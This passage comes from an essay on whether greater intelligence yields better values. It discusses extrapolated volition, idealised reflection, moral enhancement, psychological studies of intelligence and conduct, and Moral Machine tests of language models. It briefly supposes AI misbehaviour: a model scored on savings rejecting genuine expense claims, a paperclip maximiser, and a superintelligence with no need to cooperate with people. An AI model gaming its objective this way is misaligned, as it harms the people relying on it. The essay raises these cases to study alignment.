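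Yudkowsky at first proposed that the machine should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and that it should need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, so the machine would not simply follow the majority. Within days he decided that these rules were optional, because he worried they would make the system too hard to improve.

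His main reason for this indirect method is that programmers may be wrong about ethics. If they wrote a fixed list of moral principles into a superintelligence, everyone would have to live with their mistakes. Yudkowsky wonders which of our ordinary practices will one day seem as bad as slavery does now, and his examples include caging chimpanzees and sending children to school. A machine that followed our extrapolated volition would take into account the discovery that such a practice was wrong. It would even replace itself or shut down if we would want it to.

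He does not recommend that people treat their friends this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too ready to interfere for someone else's good. A superintelligence might be much better at extrapolating Fred's wishes, but he would have no way to check the result when it was far from what he wants now.

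Much depends on how far people's extrapolated wishes would agree. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that more information would bring some of them together. For example, two people who want to worship different gods would have one less source of conflict if both learned that neither god exists. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the proposal to whatever most existing people would predictably want in common. Nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips, but they could still disagree about a great deal else.

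### Whether an adviser could compare whole lives

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that any adviser could know enough to say which of a person's possible lives would be best. For example, a woman might have to choose between entering an enclosed convent at eighteen and becoming a war reporter who sees forty countries. As a nun, she would experience the convent as someone who had never known much else. An adviser who remembers the forty countries cannot experience it that way, but has to remember them to compare the two lives. The woman could live one life, lose her memory of it, and then live the other. But if she got both sets of memories back at the end, she would have to judge them from some point of view, and her temperament at that moment might determine the answer.

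Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further claim that the limitations these theories remove are fundamental to how we come to value anything. Someone who never aged and could learn the violin in an afternoon might not understand why someone else was proud of learning it in ten years. Murphy also reports Rosati's view that an idealised self's desires would lack authority over the actual person, and compares it with an objection to Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked which principles people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. His critics replied that an agreement between imaginary people does not bind real ones.

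These objections are strong against a single adviser with complete experience of every life, but much weaker against smaller improvements. Fred needed only one fact about a box, and the lawyer needed only one about herself. People also compare lives they have not lived by talking to those who have, and though they are often wrong, they do better than chance. It seems reasonable to listen to a slightly wiser version of oneself, but as the adviser becomes less like the person she advises, it is less clear why that person should follow her advice.

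### When reflection can end in different places

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, where light bounces in intricate patterns among tiny mirror-like machines. It cannot explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and it admits that the patterns are probably not conscious. Carlsmith feels drawn to a world of happy puppies instead, but the being tells him that choosing it would be a ridiculously serious mistake. The being may see something precious that he cannot, or it may now be an alien that happens to have started out as him.

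We know what counts as getting it right for Fred, because he wants the diamond throughout, but Carlsmith's aim is in question, so there may be nothing to check his answer against. Dale Dorsey, another philosopher, argues that idealisation can play very different roles in theories of this kind, and that both critics and defenders have overlooked this. Correcting a mistake about boxes does seem very different from choosing between puppies and patterns of light.

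Muehlhauser and Helm hope that people have definite underlying values. Drawing on the neuroscience of the time, they suggest that one system in the brain repeats whatever worked before, while another deliberates about goals. If the deliberating system is more consistent, each of us might have something like a utility function hidden by our habits, and researchers might be able to extract it. Carlsmith instead assumes that our beliefs, desires and habits are a jumble, and he thinks that different ways of sorting them out could produce different values.

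He gives the example of a man with three beliefs that cannot all be true:

- **A:** It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- **B:** It is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- **C:** There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Suppose Anna and Ben both start with all three beliefs, with a strength of 9 for A and 6 each for B and C. After each argument they hear, they check whether their beliefs conflict, and if so they give up the weakest. One argument, that a child's death is just as bad when it happens far away, takes 2 points from B. The other, that we have special duties to people right in front of us, takes 2 points from C. Anna hears the argument about distance first, and Ben hears it second.

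| | After one argument | Gives up | After both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A 9, B 4, C 6 | B | A 9, C 4 |
| Ben | A 9, B 6, C 4 | C | A 9, B 4 |

Anna has already given up B when she hears about special duties. C is now weaker, but nothing conflicts with it any more, so she keeps it. Ben, who has already given up C, keeps B for the same reason. Anna concludes that she ought to give her money away, and Ben buys the suit with a clear conscience. Both have heard all the arguments and are consistent, and neither is wrong about any ordinary fact. If they had heard both arguments before giving anything up, B and C would have tied at 4, and they could not have used the rule to choose which to drop.

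We cannot tell from their starting values which of them improved, because both wanted to be consistent and both succeeded. Asking them now will not help, since Anna will say that the argument about distance improved her values and Ben will say that it nearly misled him. Carlsmith points out that such approval is easy to produce. Brainwashing him into maximising paperclips could also leave him convinced that he had discovered the truth. He gives a subtler example of an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, even though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. If her idealised self has read everything, it has read the novel, become an egoist, and will be glad to have read it.

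Asking people which way of reflecting they trust may not settle this, because they may be just as divided about that. Choosing a method by asking what they would say after ideal reflection is circular, like choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

Still, Carlsmith allows that many different ways of reflecting might lead to similar values, and that partial agreement would be useful. Few of his possible selves, for instance, seem likely to want to eat as many bricks as they could. Yudkowsky recognised that different starting methods might lead to different stable results, and wanted the machine to leave options open where humanity's future choices were unpredictable. Where different ways of reflecting lead to different values, Carlsmith thinks a person cannot just try to approximate the self he would become, and has to help create it. A more intelligent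 Anna and Ben might foresee both outcomes in detail and still have to choose between them.

### Choosing to become very different

Someone considering a radical enhancement may not be able to foresee even that much. Lyreskog, in *The Non-Rationality of Radical Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, summarises an argument that he made with Alex McKeown. It uses the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which teaches people something they could not have learned without having it and may change what they care about. Having a first child is a familiar example. The argument has three premises:

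1. A choice is rational only if the person considers enough substantial information.
2. Nobody can get enough of this information before a transformative experience.
3. Human enhancements can be transformative experiences or cause them.

Lyreskog and McKeown conclude that in some cases it may be impossible, even in principle, to choose rationally to enhance oneself. The limit to "some cases" is important because a slightly better memory for names would presumably not transform anyone, whereas a new sense or a vastly greater intellect might.

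The first premise seems too demanding. People accept risky medical treatments and move to countries they have never seen, and the expected-utility rule can handle much ignorance by using probabilities. Also, if Ruth cannot know enough to accept an operation, she cannot know enough to refuse it either, because although she knows her present life, she does not know what she would be missing.

Ruth could ask people who have had the operation. Suppose 95 out of 100 are glad they had it. This is good evidence if people who had lost something important would say so. But the operation may make people glad whatever else it does to them. If 95 would be glad whether it had fulfilled their old values or replaced them, she can't learn from their answers which it does.

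Bostrom recommends exploring posthuman life gradually, so that people find out as they go which parts of themselves they are willing to give up. He recognises that someone who changed radically might no longer be the same person, and compares this with doubts about heaven. If souls must undergo a purification that removes much of what they were on earth, it is unclear whether the same people arrive. He thinks many enhancements would avoid the problem, because adding capacities threatens a person's identity less than removing them does, and education already transforms people without ending their lives. He adds that we can value things other than our own survival.

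Small steps would give Ruth more information, but she would also need to keep track of the total change. If each step reduced her remaining concern for her friends by 5 percent, she might not mind any single step, but after 50 steps she would have only about 8 percent of that concern left. By then, she would hardly care about the loss when deciding whether to take the next step.

### Reasoning better about the same values

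Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, define moral progress in a way that avoids the question of which values to end up with. They assume a fixed moral objective and ask how well a mind with limited time, information and computing power can pursue it. Such a mind has to divide its resources between breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of separate beings or groups it considers, plus the number of connections between them. Depth is how many steps ahead it follows the consequences of an action. In their simple model,

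$$\text{cost} = \alpha b + \beta b H^{p}$$

where *b* is breadth, *H* is depth, α and β are positive constants, and *p* is at least 1. If all three constants are 1 and the mind has a budget of 120, it can look 11 steps ahead with a breadth of 10, but only 2 steps ahead with a breadth of 40.

Their worked example is an online network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects the two groups. A moderator can punish just the extremists, or the extremists and the connector. Punishing the connector stops extreme views from spreading sooner, but it causes resentment that later spreads through the connector to everyone else. The model scores the results as follows, where higher is better.

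| Steps considered | Punish extremists only | Punish the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only 2 steps ahead punishes the connector, and the long-run result is about 0.32 worse than it could have been. Kanwal and colleagues call this shortfall regret. Looking 10 steps ahead avoids it. Looking further ahead would not help a moderator who lumps the connector together with the extremists, because that moderator could not choose the better option of punishing only the extremists. The numbers depend on assumptions about how resentment spreads, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't show how real networks behave.

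Moral progress, on this definition, is a reduction in expected regret for the same budget. Considering more beings is therefore not always progress, since it may leave too little capacity to work out what will happen to them. The definition also explains how people with the same values can disagree, since one may have thought about more of those affected while another has followed the consequences further. Kanwal and colleagues interpret ethical theories as different ways to use limited capacity. Utilitarians, for example, consider many people and add up their welfare, while contractualists consider fewer people in more depth, asking whether each could reasonably object.

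A superintelligence would have a far larger budget, so it could do better on both breadth and depth. But the definition takes the objective as given, so a paperclip maximiser would also reduce its regret by looking further ahead. We also couldn't use the definition to judge whether Anna or Ben had improved, because they disagree about what the objective should be.

### By whose values a change is an improvement

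We could judge a change in someone's values by the values she had before it, the values she has after it, or a standard that depends on neither.

Judging a change by the person's earlier values has the advantage that the person has a reason to want it. Anthony already wishes that he cared about people, so a treatment that made him care would be an improvement by his own standards. But a contented sociopath might have no such wish. A slave-owner in 1800 who cared only about money and his reputation might have had no values that favoured freeing anyone. Someone who believes in idealised values could reply that he did have something that favoured it, such as pity he had learned to suppress, and that clearer reflection would have brought it out. That may be true of many slave-owners, but it is a claim about their psychology, and it could have been false of some.

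If we judge by later values instead, the slave-owner who becomes an abolitionist has improved, since he is ashamed of his old life. But an abolitionist who becomes a slave-owner may also approve of the change. Later approval is weak evidence that a change was good if the change would have produced that approval whether or not it was good. Later regret is more informative, because it shows that the change failed even by the values it produced.

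Becoming an abolitionist could be an improvement by an independent standard, whatever the man thought before or afterwards. Moral realists think there is such a standard. If they are right, either Anna or Ben may have come closer to the truth about distant children, even if neither can prove it to the other. People who reject realism can still call the abolitionist better, but they are judging him by their own values. Those values give them a good reason to want slave-owners to change, though the slave-owners may not share it.

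Coherent extrapolated volition starts from the values people have now but lets them change in the ways people would want them to, and the result may surprise them. The Less Wrong discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* shows why somemight want to start from present values without fixing them in place. The post says that the future should be great "on its own terms", without locking in humanity's current moral opinions. We would not want to live under the morals of an ancient civilisation, and our descendants may feel the same about ours. But the discussion also raises the question of what "on its own terms" could mean, since a future has no built-in standard of goodness. A future full of machines that loved making paperclips would be great by its inhabitants' standards. Most of us would want to rule that out while leaving our descendants free to improve on us. To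 do both, we have to decide which ways of changing their minds we would trust.

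## Whether smarter people have better values

In most societies, parents and governments hope that teaching children to think well will also lead them to behave well. Humans have left a longer record than any other kind of mind. Psychologists have measured how people differ in intelligence and conduct, so we can check how often high intelligence and good conduct go together.

### Harris against Persson and Savulescu

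In *A Debate about Moral Enhancement*, the philosophers John Harris and Julian Savulescu (2015) both welcome technology that improves people, but they disagree about how much to expect from better thinking. Harris believes that improving people's thinking is the most reliable way to make them behave better, at least for the foreseeable future. Savulescu also wants scientists to look for biological treatments that would make people more altruistic and strengthen their sense of justice.

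Harris doubts that the treatments now available would improve conduct overall. They strengthen simple feelings of sympathy, which helped our distant ancestors cooperate in small groups. Someone who took such a drug might be quicker to help a man who fell in front of him, but less aware of people out of sight who needed help more. Harris thinks caring about people on other continents takes imagination and an ability to generalise our concern. He also worries that a drug against violence might leave a mother unable to defend her child. In *Moral enhancement and freedom*, he counts education, socialisation and parental supervision among the few methods that reliably work.

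Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that knowing what is good is not enough, because a person must also want it strongly enough to overcome selfishness and hostility to outsiders. Harris admits that we are very bad at doing what we know we should. Persson and Savulescu agree that it helps a racist to learn that the beliefs behind his racism are false, but they doubt that this removes his hostility towards foreigners. They suspect that the gap between knowing what is good and being motivated to do it may explain why people have improved so little morally, compared with their technology, since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates. Their reply does not depend on whether motivational internalism is true, since internalists also accept that people can be weak-willed.

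Harris fears that biological treatment would take away people's freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer that treated people would act for the same reasons as today's most moral people, who are not necessarily less free than anyone else.

They worry more that scientific progress makes it easier to kill. They argue that harming people is much easier than benefiting them to the same extent. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, but a group that released the virus at major airports could start a global epidemic much faster.

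Greater intelligence could therefore make the world more dangerous even if it improved the average person's motives. As an invented example, suppose that one person in a million would like to kill as many people as possible, and that 1,000 people know how to do it. If the wish is as common among them as among everyone else, the expected number of people with both the wish and the knowledge is 0.001. If cognitive enhancement gives ten million people the knowledge, that number rises to 10. It is still 5 if enhancement also halves the proportion of people who have the wish.

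Harris answers that we need science to protect us from threats such as new diseases, and he objects to holding back research until everyone has become morally better. Persson and Savulescu deny that they recommend this. They want both cognitive and moral enhancement, since finding a moral treatment will take a great deal of research. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that Persson and Savulescu's position still threatens the development of moral enhancement. Another reply, *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, questions whether the two kinds of enhancement are separate. Ritalin, a drug for attention deficit disorder, seems to serve both. Savulescu values it partly because it helps children control violent impulses, while Harris values it more because it helps them learn.

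### Knowing what is right and doing it

If Harris is right, people who reason better about ethics should usually behave better. Psychologists often measure moral reasoning with James Rest's Defining Issues Test. One of its dilemmas concerns Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he cannot afford. People rank the considerations that matter most in deciding whether he should steal it, and those who rank general principles highly score better than those who think mainly about the risk of prison. Rest put the correlation between these scores and measures of intelligence mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

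This gives some support to the knowledge claim, that a more intelligent mind knows more about what is good. But the test rewards the kind of reasoning its designer considered mature. People also have to understand its abstract statements before they can choose them, so a clever amoralist could score very well.

Professors of ethics have thought about moral questions for longer than almost anyone. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed about 570 American professors and compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors of other subjects. About 60 percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, against 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the rest. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other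 philosophers and 45 percent of the rest. Schwitzgebel and Rust also checked some conduct directly, such as whether the professors voted and answered emails that seemed to come from students, and found that the ethicists did no better overall than the other groups.

The study tests whether studying ethics improves the conduct of professors, and it finds little sign that it does. Since all these professors were presumably intelligent, it does not compare intelligent people with others. The ethicists might still have behaved worse if they had never studied ethics. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey in German-speaking countries and found that ethicists there did eat less meat but were not much better in other respects.

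### Generosity and honesty

Evidence about the general population is more encouraging. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) used public records on 1.2 million Swedes and found that cognitive ability was strongly and positively associated with charitable giving, voting and owning an eco-friendly car. These records are better evidence than a questionnaire, where people may flatter themselves.

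The association remained when Elinder and Erixson compared twins with each other. Twins usually share their parents, home and school, so these are unlikely to explain why one twin gives more than the other. But the comparison does not by itself rule out differences that arise later, such as income. If Erik scores higher than his twin Lars, gets a better job and buys an electric car, his intelligence may have raised his income without making him care more about the climate. Income seems a less likely explanation for voting, which takes time but little money.

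In Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), Erixson says that people with high cognitive ability have already embraced sustainability, and that lower costs would help persuade people unmoved by moral arguments. He may be right that intelligence makes people more responsive to moral arguments, but more intelligent people might also just understand climate change better, and we can't tell which from car ownership records.

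Wealth probably explains part of the connection. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports that people of higher social class are slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative, based on 1,106 results from 471 studies combined in *Social class and prosociality* (2025). But such a slight effect could not easily explain a strong effect of intelligence. Suppose intelligence correlates with class at 0.3 and class with generosity at 0.1. If class were the only link between intelligence and generosity, their correlation would be about 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a study in which verbal ability predicted whether and how much people gave to charity, even after the researchers allowed for income, wealth, education, health and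 personality.

Education is harder to separate from intelligence, because clever children tend to stay at school longer and schooling raises scores on intelligence tests. Researchers who control for education may therefore remove some of the effect of intelligence too. Schools also teach children to take turns, follow rules and give to good causes. Clever children may simply absorb more of this teaching because they stay longer, and a school with worse values might teach those just as well.

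PsyPost's *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life* (2020) describes a study of what might connect intelligence with helping others. Taking other people's perspective, feeling concern for them and thinking of oneself as a moral person each seemed to explain part of the connection. Concern for others is a motive, unlike perspective-taking, which is a skill, so the study gives some support to the motivation claim, that a more intelligent mind cares more about what is good. The direction of cause is less clear, because parents who teach their daughter to think of others may also read to her every night, and this upbringing could explain both her concern for others and her intelligence.

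Broader measures of character show less of a connection. Michels (2022), in the meta-analysis *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, cites evidence that cognitive ability is unrelated to honesty-humility, a trait that includes sincerity, fairness and freedom from greed. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* finds that only two of the five main personality factors, openness and neuroticism, are consistently linked with giftedness. Agreeableness, the factor closest to kindness, is not. Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, found a negative correlation (−0.24) between agreeableness and ability, although their sample was only 299 Spanish students.

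Agreeableness may combine traits that relate to intelligence in opposite ways. According to a press account on Nordot, research by the psychologist Kevin Stanek found that people with higher cognitive ability tended to be more compassionate but less polite.

### When cooperation has a price

Experimenters can also watch people choose between their own gain and someone else's. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each receive £3 if both cooperate and £1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, he gets nothing and the other gets £5. In a single round, a player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other player does.

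The calculation changes if the players may meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that the other player will cooperate until someone refuses and never again after that. A selfish player should then cooperate if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is his expected total from cooperating throughout. The right side is his expected total from refusing, which brings £5 now and £1 in every later round. Cooperating earns him at least as much as refusing if δ is at least 0.5. At 0.75, cooperating earns £12 and refusing earns £8. At 0.25, cooperating earns £4 and refusing earns about £5.33.

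The experiments described in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* broadly fit this reasoning. Yamagishi and colleagues found that people with higher IQs were more likely to make self-interested choices, perhaps only when they expected no future consequences. Proto and colleagues grouped players by intelligence and had them play repeatedly. The more intelligent groups did not cooperate more at first, but they seemed better at learning to return a partner's cooperation. When another round was less likely, the groups did not differ significantly. A meta-analysis of repeated games at American colleges, also cited in the mindfulness article, found that cooperation was 5 to 8 percent higher for every additional 100 points in a college's average score on the SAT, an admissions test.

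These results look like evidence for the achievement claim, that a more intelligent agent achieves more of its goals. Smarter players seem better at noticing when cooperation benefits them. This is good for everyone who deals with them repeatedly, but it does little to protect people they will never need again.

### Intelligence and psychopathy

Psychopaths are the nearest human equivalent to a mind that understands ethics without caring about it. Psychopathic traits include callousness, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsiveness, and people have them in varying degrees. The brilliant psychopath is a familiar figure in films. According to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who drew up the first formal criteria for psychopathy, also thought psychopaths were usually cleverer than average.

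Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that psychopathy was not associated with higher intelligence. The correlation between the two was −0.07. Intelligence had a correlation of −0.13 with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based mainly on behaviour, and −0.11 with conduct disorder. An earlier version, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, conduct problems*, reports the same figure for psychopathy and a pooled sample of 27,094 people for the analysis as a whole. Michels found a similar correlation for psychopathy, −0.075, with 34,253 people.

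A correlation of −0.07 is too small to tell from a person's IQ whether they are callous. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 48 percent of the more intelligent half of the population would have above-average psychopathy scores, compared with about 52 percent of the less intelligent half.

The true connection may be somewhat stronger. When Michels pooled the original scores of 966 people from seven studies, the correlation was −0.32. One explanation is that the people within each study were too similar. If every participant is a prisoner with a long record, there is little variation in psychopathy for intelligence to predict. Michels still thinks the larger analysis may be more credible. Researchers also often study psychopathy in prisons, which leaves out psychopaths who were clever enough to avoid arrest.

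The parts of psychopathy also relate differently to intelligence. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that more intelligent people tended to score slightly lower on the emotional side, which includes callousness, but slightly higher on the interpersonal side, which includes superficial charm. Michels found no link between intelligence and the interpersonal side, but a negative link with impulsiveness and crime. So intelligence may restrain impulsive psychopaths more than those who plan.

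Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people coldly for one's own ends, may be more relevant to a superintelligence, because a machine could be patient and law-abiding for as long as that suited its goal. Michels found a correlation of only 0.02 between intelligence and Machiavellianism, which is not significantly different from zero. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, found in a sample of 701 people that those with higher IQs tended to be less sadistic (−0.24) and less narcissistic (−0.20), but the correlation between IQ and Machiavellianism was again close to zero (−0.02).

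### Whether intelligence protects people from bias

Stanovich's distinction between intelligence and rationality helps explain why intelligence does not improve conduct more. He thinks IQ tests measure how well people can reason when told to, but not how often they do so unprompted. Suppose Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that we cannot tell, because we do not know whether Anne is married. Many of them could work through both possibilities but do not think to do it.

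People also use their ability selectively. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) describe an experiment about a car that was unusually likely to kill the occupants of other vehicles. About 78 percent of American participants thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51 percent thought Germany should ban it when it was American. This tendency to favour one's own side had very little relation to intelligence. The result suggests that intelligence does little to make people impartial, even when they only have to notice that they would judge the other country's car differently.

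Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) suggested in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that ability can make bias worse. They gave 1,111 American adults invented results from a skin cream test.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

More people got better with the cream than without it, but more people used it. About 75 percent of those who used the cream got better (223 out of 298), compared with about 84 percent of those who didn't (107 out of 128). So the cream seems to have done harm. As one would expect, people who were good with numbers were more likely to see this.

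Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. They were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among those who were poor with numbers and about 45 among those who were good with them. Kahan and colleagues inferred that people who were good with numbers used their skill to look for mistakes mainly when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

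This result became famous, but it may not be reliable. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) reported a contrary finding in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. We therefore can't safely conclude that clever people are more partisan than others, only that being good with numbers does not reliably make people less partisan.

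Clever people are not especially good at noticing their own biases. Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) described common reasoning errors to several hundred students and asked how prone they and other people were to each. Students with greater cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. Students with smaller blind spots were no better at avoiding the errors. People who rely on their intelligence to notice when their values are mistaken may be too confident that they will.

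### Better reasoning and the decline of violence

Small effects on individuals might still add up over generations. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Steven Pinker (2011) argues that violence has declined over history, partly because of better reasoning. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, with especially large gains in abstract reasoning. Pinker suggests that people who are used to thinking abstractly find it harder to treat their own interests as special. James Flynn, after whom psychologists named the rise, recalled asking his father, who was born in 1885, how he would feel if he woke up black one morning. His father called the question stupid because nobody had ever woken up black. He would not consider the hypothetical case, so an argument that depended on it could not change his mind.

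This is a plausible way for reasoning to improve values, but the timing fits only partly. Murder rates in western Europe had been falling for centuries before anyone measured intelligence. In the United States, violent crime rose steeply from the 1960s while intelligence test scores were also rising. Pinker also attributes the long decline in violence to stronger states, trade and other changes. Longer schooling may have both raised test scores and taught tolerance, and courts gave people a way to settle quarrels without violence. A rise in intelligence without these institutions might have had much less effect.

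Persson and Savulescu quote Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly in proportion to population as those of a typical tribal society. They accept that this looks like a great improvement, but add that weapons have become so powerful that one outbreak of violence could now kill everyone. The decline in violence may therefore show that people have become better without showing that they are safe. If wars became ten times rarer but each killed a hundred times as many people, expected deaths would still rise tenfold.

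### Scientists and the Nazis

Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazism. Dung adds that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. He calls the physicist Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. On this view, the intelligence that made Einstein a great physicist may also have helped him see what was wrong with Hitler.

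But Einstein was Jewish, and he did not need exceptional insight to oppose a party that wanted to drive him out. The regime began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933, and many of the scientists who left had lost their jobs or expected to. A fairer test would compare scientists whom the Nazis did not threaten with other Germans who were not threatened. Many of these scientists stayed, including Max Planck and Otto Hahn, although staying did not make them Nazis. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, supported Hitler enthusiastically and campaigned against what they called Jewish physics.

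Some Nazi leaders were very intelligent. Gustave Gilbert, a psychologist at the Nuremberg trials, gave the defendants an IQ test, and nearly all of them scored above average. Hermann Göring scored 138. Their intelligence did not prevent them from becoming Nazis, but the scores do not show that intelligence attracted anyone to Nazism, since men who rise to run a government are likely to be more intelligent than most.

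Aaronson may still be right that great scientists were less likely than other people to support Hitler. If so, their way of life could explain it as well as their intelligence could. They worked with foreign colleagues, many had Jewish friends and teachers, and their profession expected them to give reasons for what they said. A mind could be extremely intelligent without having had any of these good influences.

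### From people to other minds

Even a strong correlation between intelligence and good values among people might not extend to a superintelligence. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but height would not help an animal that could not run, catch and throw. Similarly, intelligence may improve conduct only in a creature that already has some concern for others. Nearly everyone who has taken an IQ test grew up in somebody's care, knows what pain is like and cares what other people think of them. Studies that compare people with each other therefore cannot show how intelligence would affect conduct without these things.

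Some of the correlation may also come from causes that have no equivalent in a machine. For example, childhood lead poisoning lowers intelligence, and researchers have linked it to later aggression. If a city replaces its lead pipes, its children may grow up both smarter and less aggressive, although neither change caused the other.

When intelligence does improve people's conduct, it seems to do so partly by helping them see the long-term benefits of cooperation. A superintelligence that did not need us would not gain those benefits by cooperating with us. If Railton is right that learning well and responding to others' interests have a common source, greater intelligence might still improve the conduct of a machine brought up among us, though for a different reason. The correlations between intelligence and conduct in humans are mostly small, and they would be a weak guide to a machine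 that learned in some other way.

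## Whether more capable AI systems behave better

AI systems give more direct evidence than people do about how greater intelligence affects a machine. They have no family upbringing that could also explain their behavior, and researchers can compare dozens of them at different levels of ability.

The tests measure different things. Suppose a company uses a language model to check its employees' expenses. A researcher could test the model's knowledge of people's moral judgments by asking it whether it is wrong to reject a genuine claim. She could test its preferences by asking it to choose between a world with less poverty and a world in which it has more computing power. She could test its behavior by telling it that its score depends on how much money it saves, then checking whether it rejects genuine claims. A model could answer both questions well and still reject genuine claims in the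 third test.

### What AI systems know about human moral judgments

In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, such as a child or a pensioner. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put similar dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. These models broadly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising than people were.

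Takemoto's method scores how much each of nine factors, such as age, sex and social status, affects a model's choices. If a model spares the younger person in 75 percent of otherwise similar dilemmas and the older person in 25 percent, its score for age is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5, which happens to be about the human average. A single distance then combines the differences between the model and people:

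$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (m_i - h_i)^2}$$

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is the model's score for factor *i* and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the average human score. A model that matched the human average on every factor would have a distance of 0.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. Among open-source models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, had distances of 0.7 to 0.8. Those with 1 to 3 billion had distances of 1.2 to 1.5. But bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that newer versions were not reliably closer. The distance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between version 3 and version 3.1, and GPT-4o was slightly further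 from people than the older GPT-4.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) then compared 75 models and versions of models, the largest about 3,700 times the size of the smallest. The distance fell roughly in proportion to S<sup>−0.10</sup>, where S is the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in size reduced it by about 21 percent. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models, so the trend has many exceptions.

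Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people than other models of the same size were. Takemoto's estimates imply that extended reasoning reduced the distance by about 30 percent for a model with one billion parameters, but by almost nothing for one with one trillion.

These results support part of the knowledge claim, since more capable models seem better at giving the moral answers that people give. But those answers are not always good. On average, people in the Moral Machine experiment preferred to save those of high social status (a score of about 0.3) and those who were physically fit (about 0.2). A model that matched people on everything else but gave no weight to status or fitness would have a distance of √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36, and could reduce it only by adopting these prejudices. Many of us would say this model had better values than one with a distance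 of 0.

The human averages also come mainly from people in Western countries, so a model that moved closer to them might be moving away from the judgments of people elsewhere. Choosing whom a car should hit requires no sacrifice from the model, so its choices give little evidence about the motivation claim.

### What AI systems choose when asked

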